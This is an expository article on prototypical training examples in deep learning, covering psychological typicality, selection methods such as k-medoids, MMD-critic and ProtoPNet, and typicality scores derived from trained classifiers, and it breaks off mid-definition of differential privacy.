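# Prototypical training examples in deep learning: definitions, measures and uses in interpretability

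## What a prototypical example is

A prototypical training example is a member of a dataset that represents its class, or the whole dataset, especially well. A neural network learns from thousands or millions of examples, far more than anyone can look through, but a few prototypical ones might show a person what the data contain and what the network has learned from them. Researchers have defined "represents well" in several ways, which may not all mean the same thing.

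In a collection of handwritten digits, most writers draw a 3 as two open curves, one above the other, and an image of such a 3 is a *prototypical* example. Some writers give the digit a flat top and a sharp corner. An image of that kind is correctly labelled but unusual for its class, so it is an *atypical* example. Occasionally an image of a 9 is labelled as a 3, which makes it a *mislabelled* example. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) sorts 3s from a standard digit collection by how well the rest of the data represents each one, and a 9 labelled as a 3 appears at the poorly represented end.

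A *typicality score* is a number that ranks examples from well represented to poorly represented, and the examples at the poorly represented end are *outliers*. The flat-topped 3 and the stray 9 can both be outliers on the same score, though anyone cleaning the data would want to keep the 3 and relabel the 9.

### Typicality in human categories

The idea of a prototypical example comes from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people readily judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, and that they largely agree about which ones. For instance, they consider a chair a better example of furniture than a telephone. Her work challenged the older view that a category is a definition that a thing either meets or doesn't.

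Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes a member of a category typical. They used six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with twenty members in each. Rosch had already asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Four hundred students then listed attributes of the members, such as "has legs" or "you drive it", with ninety seconds per member. Each attribute's weight was the number of members in the category that had it, and each member's score was the sum of its attributes' weights. A member therefore scores high if many other members share its attributes.

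To compare the sums with the ratings, Rosch and Mervis used a *rank correlation*, which is also the usual tool for comparing typicality scores in machine learning. It discards the scores themselves and keeps only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items with no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. If two orderings of five items differ only by a swap of the top two, the value is 0.9. A high value means that two scores order items similarly, but they may not measure the same thing.

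Rosch and Mervis found that an item's typicality correlated with how widely its attributes were shared within its category, with coefficients from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit, the counts were 16 and none. Typical members also shared fewer attributes with members of contrasting categories. This early account of typicality therefore included both closeness to an item's own category and distance from others. A typicality score for images may use either or both.

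Differences in typicality appear in people's behaviour as well as in their ratings. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) reviews experiments in which people confirmed that a thing belonged to a category faster when it was typical. Rosch also called "the prototype" of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction", because researchers only have judgements of how typical things are. Those judgements rule out some accounts of how the mind stores categories but are consistent with more than one.

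The main rival to a stored prototype is the *exemplar* account, on which people compare a new case with particular cases they remember. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, gave it a precise form. The probability that a person puts a new item $x$ in category $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)},$$

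where the sums run over the remembered members and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Medin and Schaffer computed $s$ by multiplying the similarities on separate dimensions such as colour, shape and size, so a single large difference can cancel any amount of likeness elsewhere.

Multiplying also gives close matches extra weight. Suppose each mismatched dimension multiplies similarity by 0.5. An item that differs from one remembered member in one dimension and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both in two dimensions has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although both items have four mismatches. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, this model fitted people's choices better than the prototype models did.

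A typical item lies near the average of its class and also has many similar neighbours in memory, so we cannot decide between the two accounts from typicality ratings alone. The accounts differ on unusual members. For example, a flat-topped 3 is far from the average 3 but may be very close to several other flat-topped ones.

Later experiments have given mixed results on whether prototype or exemplar models better describe how people categorize. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, collected more than 500,000 judgements of 10,000 small photographs. When each photograph was represented by a neural network's internal activations, simple prototype models predicted people's choices about as well as exemplar models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations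 in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, had 44 students learn two categories of cartoon robots. The share of students whom a prototype model fitted best grew with practice, but over the whole session the exemplar model fitted 26 of the 44 better. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, a prototype model fitted 41 of 71 participants best and an exemplar model 14. People probably use both prototypes and exemplars, in proportions that depend on the material and on how long they have practised.

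### Classifiers and their data

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to a class. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers. Engineers use a *training set* of labelled examples to set those numbers, then measure accuracy on a *test set* kept out of training.

For each image, the network produces a probability for every class. Its *confidence* is the highest of these probabilities. Its *loss* is a penalty that training is designed to reduce, usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Confidence and loss can both be high for the same image. If the network gives the stray 9 a 0.99 probability of being a 9, its confidence is high, but so is its loss, because the recorded label is 3 and gets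 a probability of at most 0.01.

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. An image lies close to it if a small change to the pixels would change the classifier's answer. Carlini and colleagues found that handwritten 1s tend to lie close to the boundary even though the classifier labels them with very high confidence.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input internally. Images that the network treats alike have similar embeddings, so researchers often measure similarity by the distance between embeddings. This is usually better than comparing pixels, because shifting a digit slightly to the left changes many pixels but not which digit it is. Embeddings differ between networks, so an example that is central to its class in one network may not be central in another.

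Four image collections recur in this research. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, several of which are easy to confuse, such as shirts, T-shirts and pullovers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Battleday and colleagues took their photographs from it. The most widely used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

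### The middle of a class and a summary of it

In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) informally defined prototypes as a fairly small number of samples which, if well chosen, "can serve as a summary of the original data set". Later authors often repeat this definition. Bien and Tibshirani wanted to use as few prototypes as possible while ensuring that every training example was near a prototype of its own class and not near one of another class.

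Being central is a different requirement from being part of a good summary, because centrality is a property of a single example, while a summary has to be judged as a set. Suppose a class has 1,000 images of the digit 3, of which 900 are round and 100 have flat tops. The ten most central images will all be round and nearly interchangeable, so a person who saw only those ten wouldn't learn that some people write a 3 with a flat top. A good summary of just two images would include one of each kind, even though the flat-topped one is far from the middle of the class.

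Bien and Tibshirani's results show how a central example can differ from a summary of a class. They applied their method to 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes (an older collection than MNIST). It selected 7s with and without a serif, and avoided 7s that looked too much like 1s. The first image it picked was a 1 that was close to 986 of the 1,005 1s in the training set. One central example nearly summarizes a class with so little variety.

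In the version of the summary that classified new digits most accurately, the method kept seven of the 1,005 1s but 551 of the 658 3s. That summary had 3,372 images, and after the first 458, each additional image covered no new training example except itself. It would be odd to call those other 2,914 images typical, since the method added them because no image already chosen was close enough to represent them. A looser setting gives about a hundred images, so the number of "prototypes" in a dataset depends heavily on how close two images must be for one to represent the other.

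Deep learning researchers still use the same word for both ideas. Some methods choose a set of examples to match the whole dataset, for instance by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections of points are. Others rank examples individually, as Carlini and colleagues did using five scores computed from trained networks. An example is therefore prototypical only relative to some measure, and a claim about prototypical examples means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

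### Influence, errors and averages

An *influential* example is a training example whose removal would change a given prediction, and it need not be prototypical. Removing one plain 3 from a training set with thousands of them has almost no effect on the network. Carlini and colleagues trained many networks on MNIST, leaving out one training example each time, and found no statistically significant difference in the predictions for individual test images. MNIST is large and repetitive, so a smaller or more varied dataset could well give a different result. An atypical example is more likely to be influential. If the training set contains only one flat-topped 3, the network's prediction for a flat-topped 3 in the test set may depend on it. Influence also concerns a particular prediction, whereas typicality describes how an example relates to its class or dataset.

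Telling atypical examples from mislabelled ones is harder, since both can have low typicality scores. In MNIST, 1s written with a serif and a base line are rare but valid, and Carlini and colleagues isolated all of them by looking for images on which their scores disagreed. Among the poorly represented "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST, they found many garments that belonged in the T-shirt or dress class, and some that were ambiguous. More images like the rare 1s would be worth collecting, whereas a dress labelled "shirt" should be relabelled or dropped.

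One popular method has a misleading name. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed a classifier for new classes of which it gets only a handful of labelled examples. For each class $k$, the network $f$ embeds the examples in the set $S_k$ and averages the results:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x).$$

A prototypical network assigns a new image to the class $k$ whose average embedding, $c_k$, is nearest. Snell and colleagues call $c_k$ a prototype, but in general no training image has that exact embedding unless the class has only one example. This matters to anyone who wants to look at a prototype. Bien and Tibshirani noted that averaged digits were blurrier and less varied than real ones, and that an average of hundreds of English words would hardly be interpretable.

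This leaves three empirical questions about prototypical examples. Do the various typicality scores measure the same property, so that an image ranked near the top by one is usually ranked near the top by the others? If so, is that property plain appearance, frequency, ease of learning, distance from the decision boundary, or some mixture of these? Does seeing such examples help people predict what a classifier will do, or find what is wrong with it?

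## Formal definitions: examples chosen to represent a dataset

Several definitions of a prototypical example need only a way to measure how similar two examples are. Each defines prototypes as the examples that best represent the dataset, but they differ in what it means to represent it. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 10 can illustrate the differences. The first three form a group with 1 in the middle, and 10 is far from all of them, like a very odd handwritten 3 among three ordinary ones.

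### Medoids and covers

The simplest of these methods is *k-medoids*. The user chooses a number $k$, and the method looks for the $k$ members of the dataset $X$, called medoids, that minimise the total distance from each example to its nearest medoid:

$$\min_{M \subset X,\ |M|=k}\ \sum_{x \in X}\ \min_{m \in M} d(x,m).$$

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that medoids can serve as prototypes because they are real data points. For the four numbers 0, 1, 2 and 10, the best two medoids are 1 and 10, with a total distance of 2, compared with 9 for 0 and 2. With a single medoid, 1 and 2 tie at 11, since 2 is further from 0 but closer to 10. A remote example can therefore pull a medoid away from the middle of the main group.

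Running k-medoids on each class separately ignores the other classes. In a simulation with overlapping classes, Bien and Tibshirani found that medoids chosen this way gave an erratic boundary between them. The user also has to decide how many medoids each class gets. Their own method avoids both problems by treating selection as a *set-cover* problem. The user fixes a radius $\varepsilon$, and a prototype covers every example closer to it than $\varepsilon$. The method then minimises

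$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \times (\text{number of prototypes}).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is not covered by any prototype of its own class, and 0 otherwise, while $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover it. Bien and Tibshirani usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of examples. At that value, the number of prototypes only breaks ties between solutions for which the other two terms have the same sum.

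Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Bien and Tibshirani preferred a *greedy* search, which adds one prototype at a time and never removes one. Each step adds the example with the largest gain. An example's gain is the number of examples of its class that it newly covers, minus the number of examples of other classes that it covers, minus $\lambda$. The search stops when no gain is positive.

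With a radius of 1.5, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 and all four numbers in one class, choosing 1 covers three examples, for a gain of 2.75. Choosing 10 then covers only 10 itself, for a gain of 0.75, so both become prototypes. If another class had an example at 9.5, the gain for 10 would be 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the method would leave 10 uncovered. The gain is thus higher for candidates close to examples of their own class and lower for those close to examples of other classes. Rosch and Mervis found the same two properties in typical furniture and fruit.

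Older work on shrinking a training set without losing accuracy includes *condensation* methods. Bien and Tibshirani note that these tend to keep examples near the boundary between classes, whereas their set-cover method keeps examples from the most uniform regions. A small set that is good for classification may therefore contain few typical examples. But the set-cover prototypes also classified well. Labeling each postal digit in the test set by its nearest prototype produced 2.49% errors, against 3.09% when every training image was available for comparison. The 2.49% is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest error among the radii they tried.

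These results depend on the distance Bien and Tibshirani used, *tangent distance*, which largely ignores a digit's thickness and slant. Under it, the average distance between two 1s is less than half that for any other digit, which is why so few 1s could cover the class. The examples don't have to be lists of numbers. Bien and Tibshirani also ran the method on 1,708 proteins, which they compared by the short sequences they shared.

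### Distance to a cluster centre

*k-means* is a close relative of k-medoids, but its centres don't have to be members of the dataset. It divides the data into $k$ groups and represents each group by its average, choosing the groups so that the squared distances from examples to averages are small. The distance to the nearest average then gives every example a score,

$$s(x) = \min_{j}\ \lVert f(x) - \mu_j \rVert,$$

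where $f(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the centres. A low score means that the example is typical. Sorscher and colleagues used this kind of score for data pruning, which means training on a selected part of a dataset. It is cheap, since it needs only one trained network and no labels, and it ranks the whole dataset instead of returning a short list.

The ranking can change greatly with the number of centres. With one centre, at 3.25, 2 is the most typical of the four numbers and 10 the least. With two centres, at 1 and 10, both 1 and 10 score zero, so 10 becomes joint most typical because it has a centre to itself. In a collection of a million photographs, a single odd one will rarely get its own centre, but a group of a few hundred nearly identical odd ones might.

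Scoring examples without labels can also leave labelling errors undetected. A clear 9 mislabelled as a 3 lies close to the centre of the 9s, so it scores as typical. Its distance from the centre of the 3s would reveal the mistake, but that is a different score, which requires labels.

### Matching the whole dataset

The methods above check whether each example has a representative nearby. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced *MMD-critic*, which checks whether the prototypes as a group are distributed like the data. MMD, short for *maximum mean discrepancy*, is calculated with a *kernel* $k(x,y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as examples get further apart, faster if $\gamma$ is larger.

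For a dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and prototypes $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,z_j)\;+\;\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which does not depend on the prototypes. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many examples. The last term raises it when the prototypes resemble each other, so adding a second copy of a good prototype helps little. Jitkrittum (2017) calls these two terms relevancy and redundancy in slides about the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* Geometrically, a suitable kernel corresponds to placing every example in a space where similarity is an inner product, and the discrepancy is the distance in that space between the average of the data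 and the average of the prototypes.

MMD-critic selects prototypes greedily, each time adding the example that leaves the squared discrepancy lowest. Let two of the four numbers have similarity 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1, 0.1 at distance 2, and 0 beyond that. There are sixteen ordered pairs, counting each number with itself, and their similarities add up to 6.2, so the first term is 6.2/16 = 0.3875. If the only prototype is 1, its similarities to the four numbers are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. The middle term is then (2/4) × 2 = 1, the last term is also 1, and the squared discrepancy is 0.3875 − 1 + 1 = 0.3875. The same calculation for the other candidates gives:

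| Candidate | Squared discrepancy as the only prototype | Squared discrepancy when added to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5875 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.3875 | – |
| 2 | 0.5875 | 0.2375 |
| 10 | 0.8875 | 0.1375 |

Once 1 is a prototype, the number 10 is the best second choice, even though it was the worst first choice. The numbers 0 and 2 mostly repeat 1, while 10 covers a region that nothing else covers. An isolated point can therefore become a prototype even though it isn't typical.

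However, MMD-critic doesn't guarantee that isolated points get a representative. The pair 0 and 2 leaves 10 unrepresented, but its squared discrepancy is 0.1375, the same as for 1 and 10, because it matches the main group more closely. The greedy search never considers this pair because it has already chosen 1. Under k-medoids, 1 and 10 are clearly better than 0 and 2, with a total distance of 2 rather than 9, because an unrepresented point adds more to the total the further away it is. In MMD-critic with this kernel, the discrepancy would be the same whether the isolated number was 10 or 1,000.

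The difficulty arises partly because MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. When the prototypes are 1 and 10, the 10 makes up half of the summary but only a quarter of the data. *ProtoDash*, the method of *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), also learns a weight for each prototype. Weights of 0.5 for 1 and 0.25 for 10 reduce the squared discrepancy to 0.075. With their best weights, 0 and 2 reach about 0.097, so the two pairs no longer tie. *SPOT* (2021) replaces the discrepancy with *optimal transport*, which measures how much movement it would take to bring the whole dataset onto the prototypes.

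A greedy search can also miss the best set. With a third prototype, MMD-critic keeps 1 and 10 and adds 0 or 2, for a squared discrepancy of 0.065, whereas 0, 2 and 10 together would give 0.043. MMD-critic maximises the constant first term minus the squared discrepancy. A theorem guarantees that the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of this objective if adding an example never lowers it and the benefit of adding any given example shrinks as the set grows.

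Jitkrittum lists strict conditions on the kernel that ensure both. If every example has similarity 1 to itself, no two different examples may have a similarity above $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$. This limit is 1/85 for four examples and about one billionth for a thousand. Under a kernel that meets it, practically every example is unlike every other, so there is hardly anything to summarize. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the greedy search may still do well with ordinary kernels, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

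The evidence that it does well comes from experiments. Jitkrittum reports that, on the same postal digits, a classifier using the nearest MMD-critic prototype made about as many errors as, or fewer than, one using set-cover prototypes or medoids. The advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, which are the ones a person would look at.

### Criticisms

The second half of MMD-critic finds *criticisms*, examples to show beside the prototypes because the prototypes represent them badly. It uses the *witness function*, which compares how densely the dataset and the prototypes fill the neighbourhood of a point $x$:

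$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x,z_j).$$

The value is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic picks as criticisms the examples, other than prototypes, for which $w$ is furthest from zero in either direction. It also adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, a term that favours criticisms unlike each other. Without this term, many of the criticisms could be near-copies of one strange image. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a slightly different rule, which takes only the largest positive values and so finds only examples that the prototypes under-represent.

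If 1 is the only prototype, the witness function is 0.25 at 10 and −0.1 at both 0 and 2, so 10 is the criticism. If 10 is added as a prototype, the function is 0.15 at 0 and 2, and these two ordinary numbers become the strongest criticisms. Whether an example is a prototype or a criticism can therefore depend only on how many prototypes the user asked for.

Criticisms are not necessarily errors. Kim and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, representing each photograph by an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The criticisms that Jitkrittum shows include a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. All are valid pictures of dogs, and costumes may be fairly common. Kim and colleagues also tested whether such a display is useful in a small pilot with people.

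### Embedding, kernel and number

Given a distance and a number of prototypes, each of these definitions scores a set of prototypes, for example by how many examples it leaves uncovered or by its discrepancy from the data. Anyone can check these scores and use them to compare sets. The scores don't measure whether the distance is sensible.

Poché and colleagues stress that the space in which a method measures distance matters a great deal. Prototypes chosen from a network's embedding summarise the data as that network represents them, while prototypes chosen from raw pixels summarise the data alone, because pixel distances reveal little about any particular network. A viewer cannot tell from either kind *why* two images count as similar. If both show a round red object, a person may attribute the similarity to colour when the network relies on shape.

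The kernel's width matters just as much. If it is so narrow that every example is similar only to itself, all single prototypes are equally good. If it is so wide that every pair has similarity 1, any single example is a perfect summary, with a discrepancy of zero. Useful widths are in between, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. Labels can also be built into the kernel. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary Gaussian kernel in their digit experiment with one that sets the similarity between examples from different classes to zero. Jitkrittum reports that the ordinary kernel was slightly more accurate.

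### Prototypes inside a classifier

The methods described so far all search for examples in a fixed embedding. Other methods build prototypes into the classifier. The network learns these prototypes together with the embedding and uses them to make its predictions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, did this with a *prototype layer*. An encoder $f$ turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the layer stores $m$ lists of the same length, $p_1,\dots,p_m$. For each new image the layer computes the squared distances $\lVert f(x)-p_j\rVert^2$, and a weighted sum of these distances gives a score for each class. A decoder can turn any $p_j$ back into an image for a person to look at. Training reduces the classification error and the decoder's reconstruction error, together with two further costs:

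$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2.$$

$R_1$ keeps every prototype close to some training example, and $R_2$ keeps every training example close to some prototype. K-means also minimises $R_2$, but it can only move the centres, while this network can also move the examples by changing the embedding. A prototype may therefore end up in the middle of its class because training has gathered the class's examples around it.

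Li and colleagues tested the effects of $R_1$ and $R_2$ on a network that named the viewing angle in rendered pictures of cars. When they removed $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real pictures. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly alike and the set no longer represented all the data. On MNIST, a network with fifteen prototypes reached 99.22% test accuracy, against 99.23% and 99.24% for two similar networks without a prototype layer. Three of its prototypes were 6s with different loops and angles. For one test image of a 6, the squared distances to these three were 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, smaller than the distance to any other prototype.

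One of the fifteen prototypes looked like a 2, but its distance also counted heavily towards the scores for 7 and 8, so it didn't belong to a single class. The prototype images come from the decoder, not the dataset, although $R_1$ keeps the stored lists close to some training examples. The car prototypes all had the same average colour, and those for Fashion-MNIST lost details such as stripes and collars, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of what the network ignores.

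### Prototypical parts

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) removed the decoder and made every prototype correspond to a piece of a real training image. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images instead of whole images. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species.

To classify a photograph, ProtoPNet first turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own embedding. It then finds the patch closest to each prototype. If the squared distance between the two is $d^2$, the similarity is

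$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. Finally, the score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities. In an illustration with a clay-coloured sparrow, the best-matching patch has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 to one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and any other. With only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

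Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the embedding and the prototypes while the final weights stay fixed. One loss term draws at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same species, so that a person can look at the patch. The third stage readjusts the final weights. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much the replacement can lower the correct species' score, under conditions that include the patch embedding being close to the learned prototype.

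These costs make a ProtoPNet prototype *distinctive*, which is not quite the same as typical. If nearly every sparrow in the collection has a brown back, a brown back is typical of each species but a poor prototype for any one of them, because it also matches the others. The photograph that supplies the patch may be unusual in every other respect, and the patch might not show a bird at all. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) report in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that ProtoPNet's inventors found some prototypes that focused on the background and proposed removing them after training.

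The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable: the model's final step is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third is an empirical claim, and prototypes that show background are evidence against it. Experiments with users are needed to determine whether people can follow the resulting explanations.

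### A wider use of the word

In later networks, prototypes are less closely tied to training examples, and recent surveys have broadened the term "prototype" to include them. Schlinge and colleagues classify the designs by whether classes can share a prototype and by whether the network stores prototypes at all. In ProtoPool, classes share a pool of prototypes. In PIPNet, the network's internal grid of numbers serves directly as a set of maps showing where each prototype is present, so there is no stored vector to compare patches with. A person can still see which image regions activate such a prototype most, but the network doesn't use any single example as its reference.

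In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define prototype learning more broadly, by the presence of "explicit reference structures" that summarize patterns shared by groups of observations. These structures include image patches, the class averages of prototypical networks, probability distributions, sentences that describe a clinical finding, and prototypes that guide training but that the finished network no longer uses. The survey covers only methods whose prototypes play a part in training the network. This would exclude k-medoids and MMD-critic when applied to an existing dataset, although they return actual examples and many of the included methods don't.

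Under this broad meaning, a model's use of prototypes is weak evidence that a person can understand it. Le and colleagues write that comparing inputs with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. Of the 101 medical studies they analysed closely, 26 gave explanations based on image parts or whole cases, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful to what the model computes.

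## Scores read from trained networks

An ordinary classifier stores no prototypes, but it classifies some examples correctly almost from the start of training and keeps changing its predictions for others until late in training. Researchers use differences like these to score how typical each example is. These scores require neither a kernel nor a preset number of prototypes, but they depend on the network and how it was trained.

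Carlini and colleagues, who first circulated their work as *Prototypical Examples in Deep Learning*, deliberately left "well represented" undefined. They used five scores, each based on a different possible meaning of the phrase, to see where the rankings agreed and differed. They kept only scores that were stable and seemed to reflect the data rather than one particular network. Without a prior definition, a score for an example can't be checked against an outside standard, so the evidence for these scores is their agreement with one another and with people's judgements.

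### Distance to an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier changes its answer. An image that well represents its class should be hard to alter in this way. The score is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+\delta)\neq c(x),$$

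where $c(x)$ is the class the network assigns to $x$. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and a large distance means that the image is typical.

If the boundary is a straight line, the distance has a simple formula. A classifier that decides by the sign of $3x_1+4x_2$ gives the point (2, 1) a value of 10, and dividing by 5, the length of (3, 4), gives a distance of 2. The boundary of a deep network has no such formula, so a program has to search for a small change to the image that crosses the boundary. It computes the *gradient* of the loss, which lists how strongly each pixel affects the loss, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. The search gives only an upper limit on the distance, since a better search might find a smaller change.

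Carlini and colleagues measured the change by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, is a faster but less accurate alternative. Their search was 10 to 100 times slower than Stock and Cisse's earlier method, which counted the steps an attack needed. The score also has no clear meaning for tasks such as translation, where it is hard to say what counts as a successful attack.

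The formula doesn't use the recorded label. If a network confidently classifies the stray 9 among the 3s as a 9, that image may be far from the boundary and so score as typical.

### Change after further training

A network should give a well-represented example the same answer whether or not the example was in its training set, because similar examples would make up for its absence. Testing this directly requires training a new network for each omitted example. *Holdout retraining* is a substitute that requires less computation. An engineer trains a network in the usual way, then continues training it at a lower learning rate on a separate, held-out set until the loss stops falling. The score is the difference between the network's predictions for the original example before and after retraining.

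Carlini and colleagues measured the difference with the symmetric *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For predictions $p$ and $q$ over the classes $k$, the divergence in one direction is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

and the symmetric version adds the divergence in the other direction. If there are two classes and the probability of one falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the symmetric divergence is 0.007. If it falls to 0.90, the divergence is 0.216. The plain 3 should change little, since the held-out set has many plain 3s, while a 3 that the network had simply memorised can drift back towards another class.

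The second stage has to start from the first network's weights, because when Carlini and colleagues trained the second network from scratch, random differences between the two runs made the rankings unstable. The method needs one full training run, some further training and a held-out set, but no search for each image. It works only for examples the network trained on, so Carlini and colleagues swapped the training and held-out sets to score test images.

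A later, related measure, *second-split forgetting time*, also involves training the network further on held-out data. It measures when the network starts to misclassify the original example (described in the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, 2024), rather than how far its prediction has moved by the end.

### Agreement and confidence

Two of the scores need several networks trained for the same task, called an *ensemble*. *Confidence* is the average, over the $N$ networks, of the highest probability each one gives to any class:

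$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k f_i(x)_k.$$

*Ensemble agreement* compares the networks' predictions with each other, on the view that many kinds of network should find a typical example easy. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and at most $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The score averages this over all pairs of networks:

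$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JS}\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big).$$

A low average means the networks agree. The table compares the two scores for four invented images, each classified by three models that choose between two classes.

| Image | Probability of class 1 from each model | Mean confidence | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.99, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.175 |
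| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.283 |
| D | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For image B, the model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.10 gives the other class 0.90, so the mean confidence is (0.99 + 0.55 + 0.90)/3 = 0.81. This is still fairly high, although one model firmly assigns the image to the other class. The divergences between B's three pairs of predictions are 0.167, 0.499 and 0.124, which add up to 0.790. The formula averages nine comparisons, counting each pair twice and including each model's zero divergence from itself, so the result is 2 × 0.790/9 = 0.175, nearly 200 times the value for A.

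Image C shows the weakness of mean confidence more clearly, because it has a higher mean than A even though one model is almost certain that C belongs to the other class. Agreement ignores how confident the models are. All three are equally undecided about D, so their divergence is zero and D scores as the most typical of the four images. Neither formula uses the recorded label, so an image that every model confidently assigns to the wrong class scores as typical on both.

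Carlini and colleagues describe ensembles of models of different sizes trained on different subsets of the data, but for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they mention only different random starting weights in their appendix. For ImageNet they used eleven ready-made networks of various designs. Agreement among networks that differ only in their starting weights is weaker evidence that an example is easy for "many types of models" than agreement among networks of different designs.

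### Learning under differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that a training procedure reveals little about any single example. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one example. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

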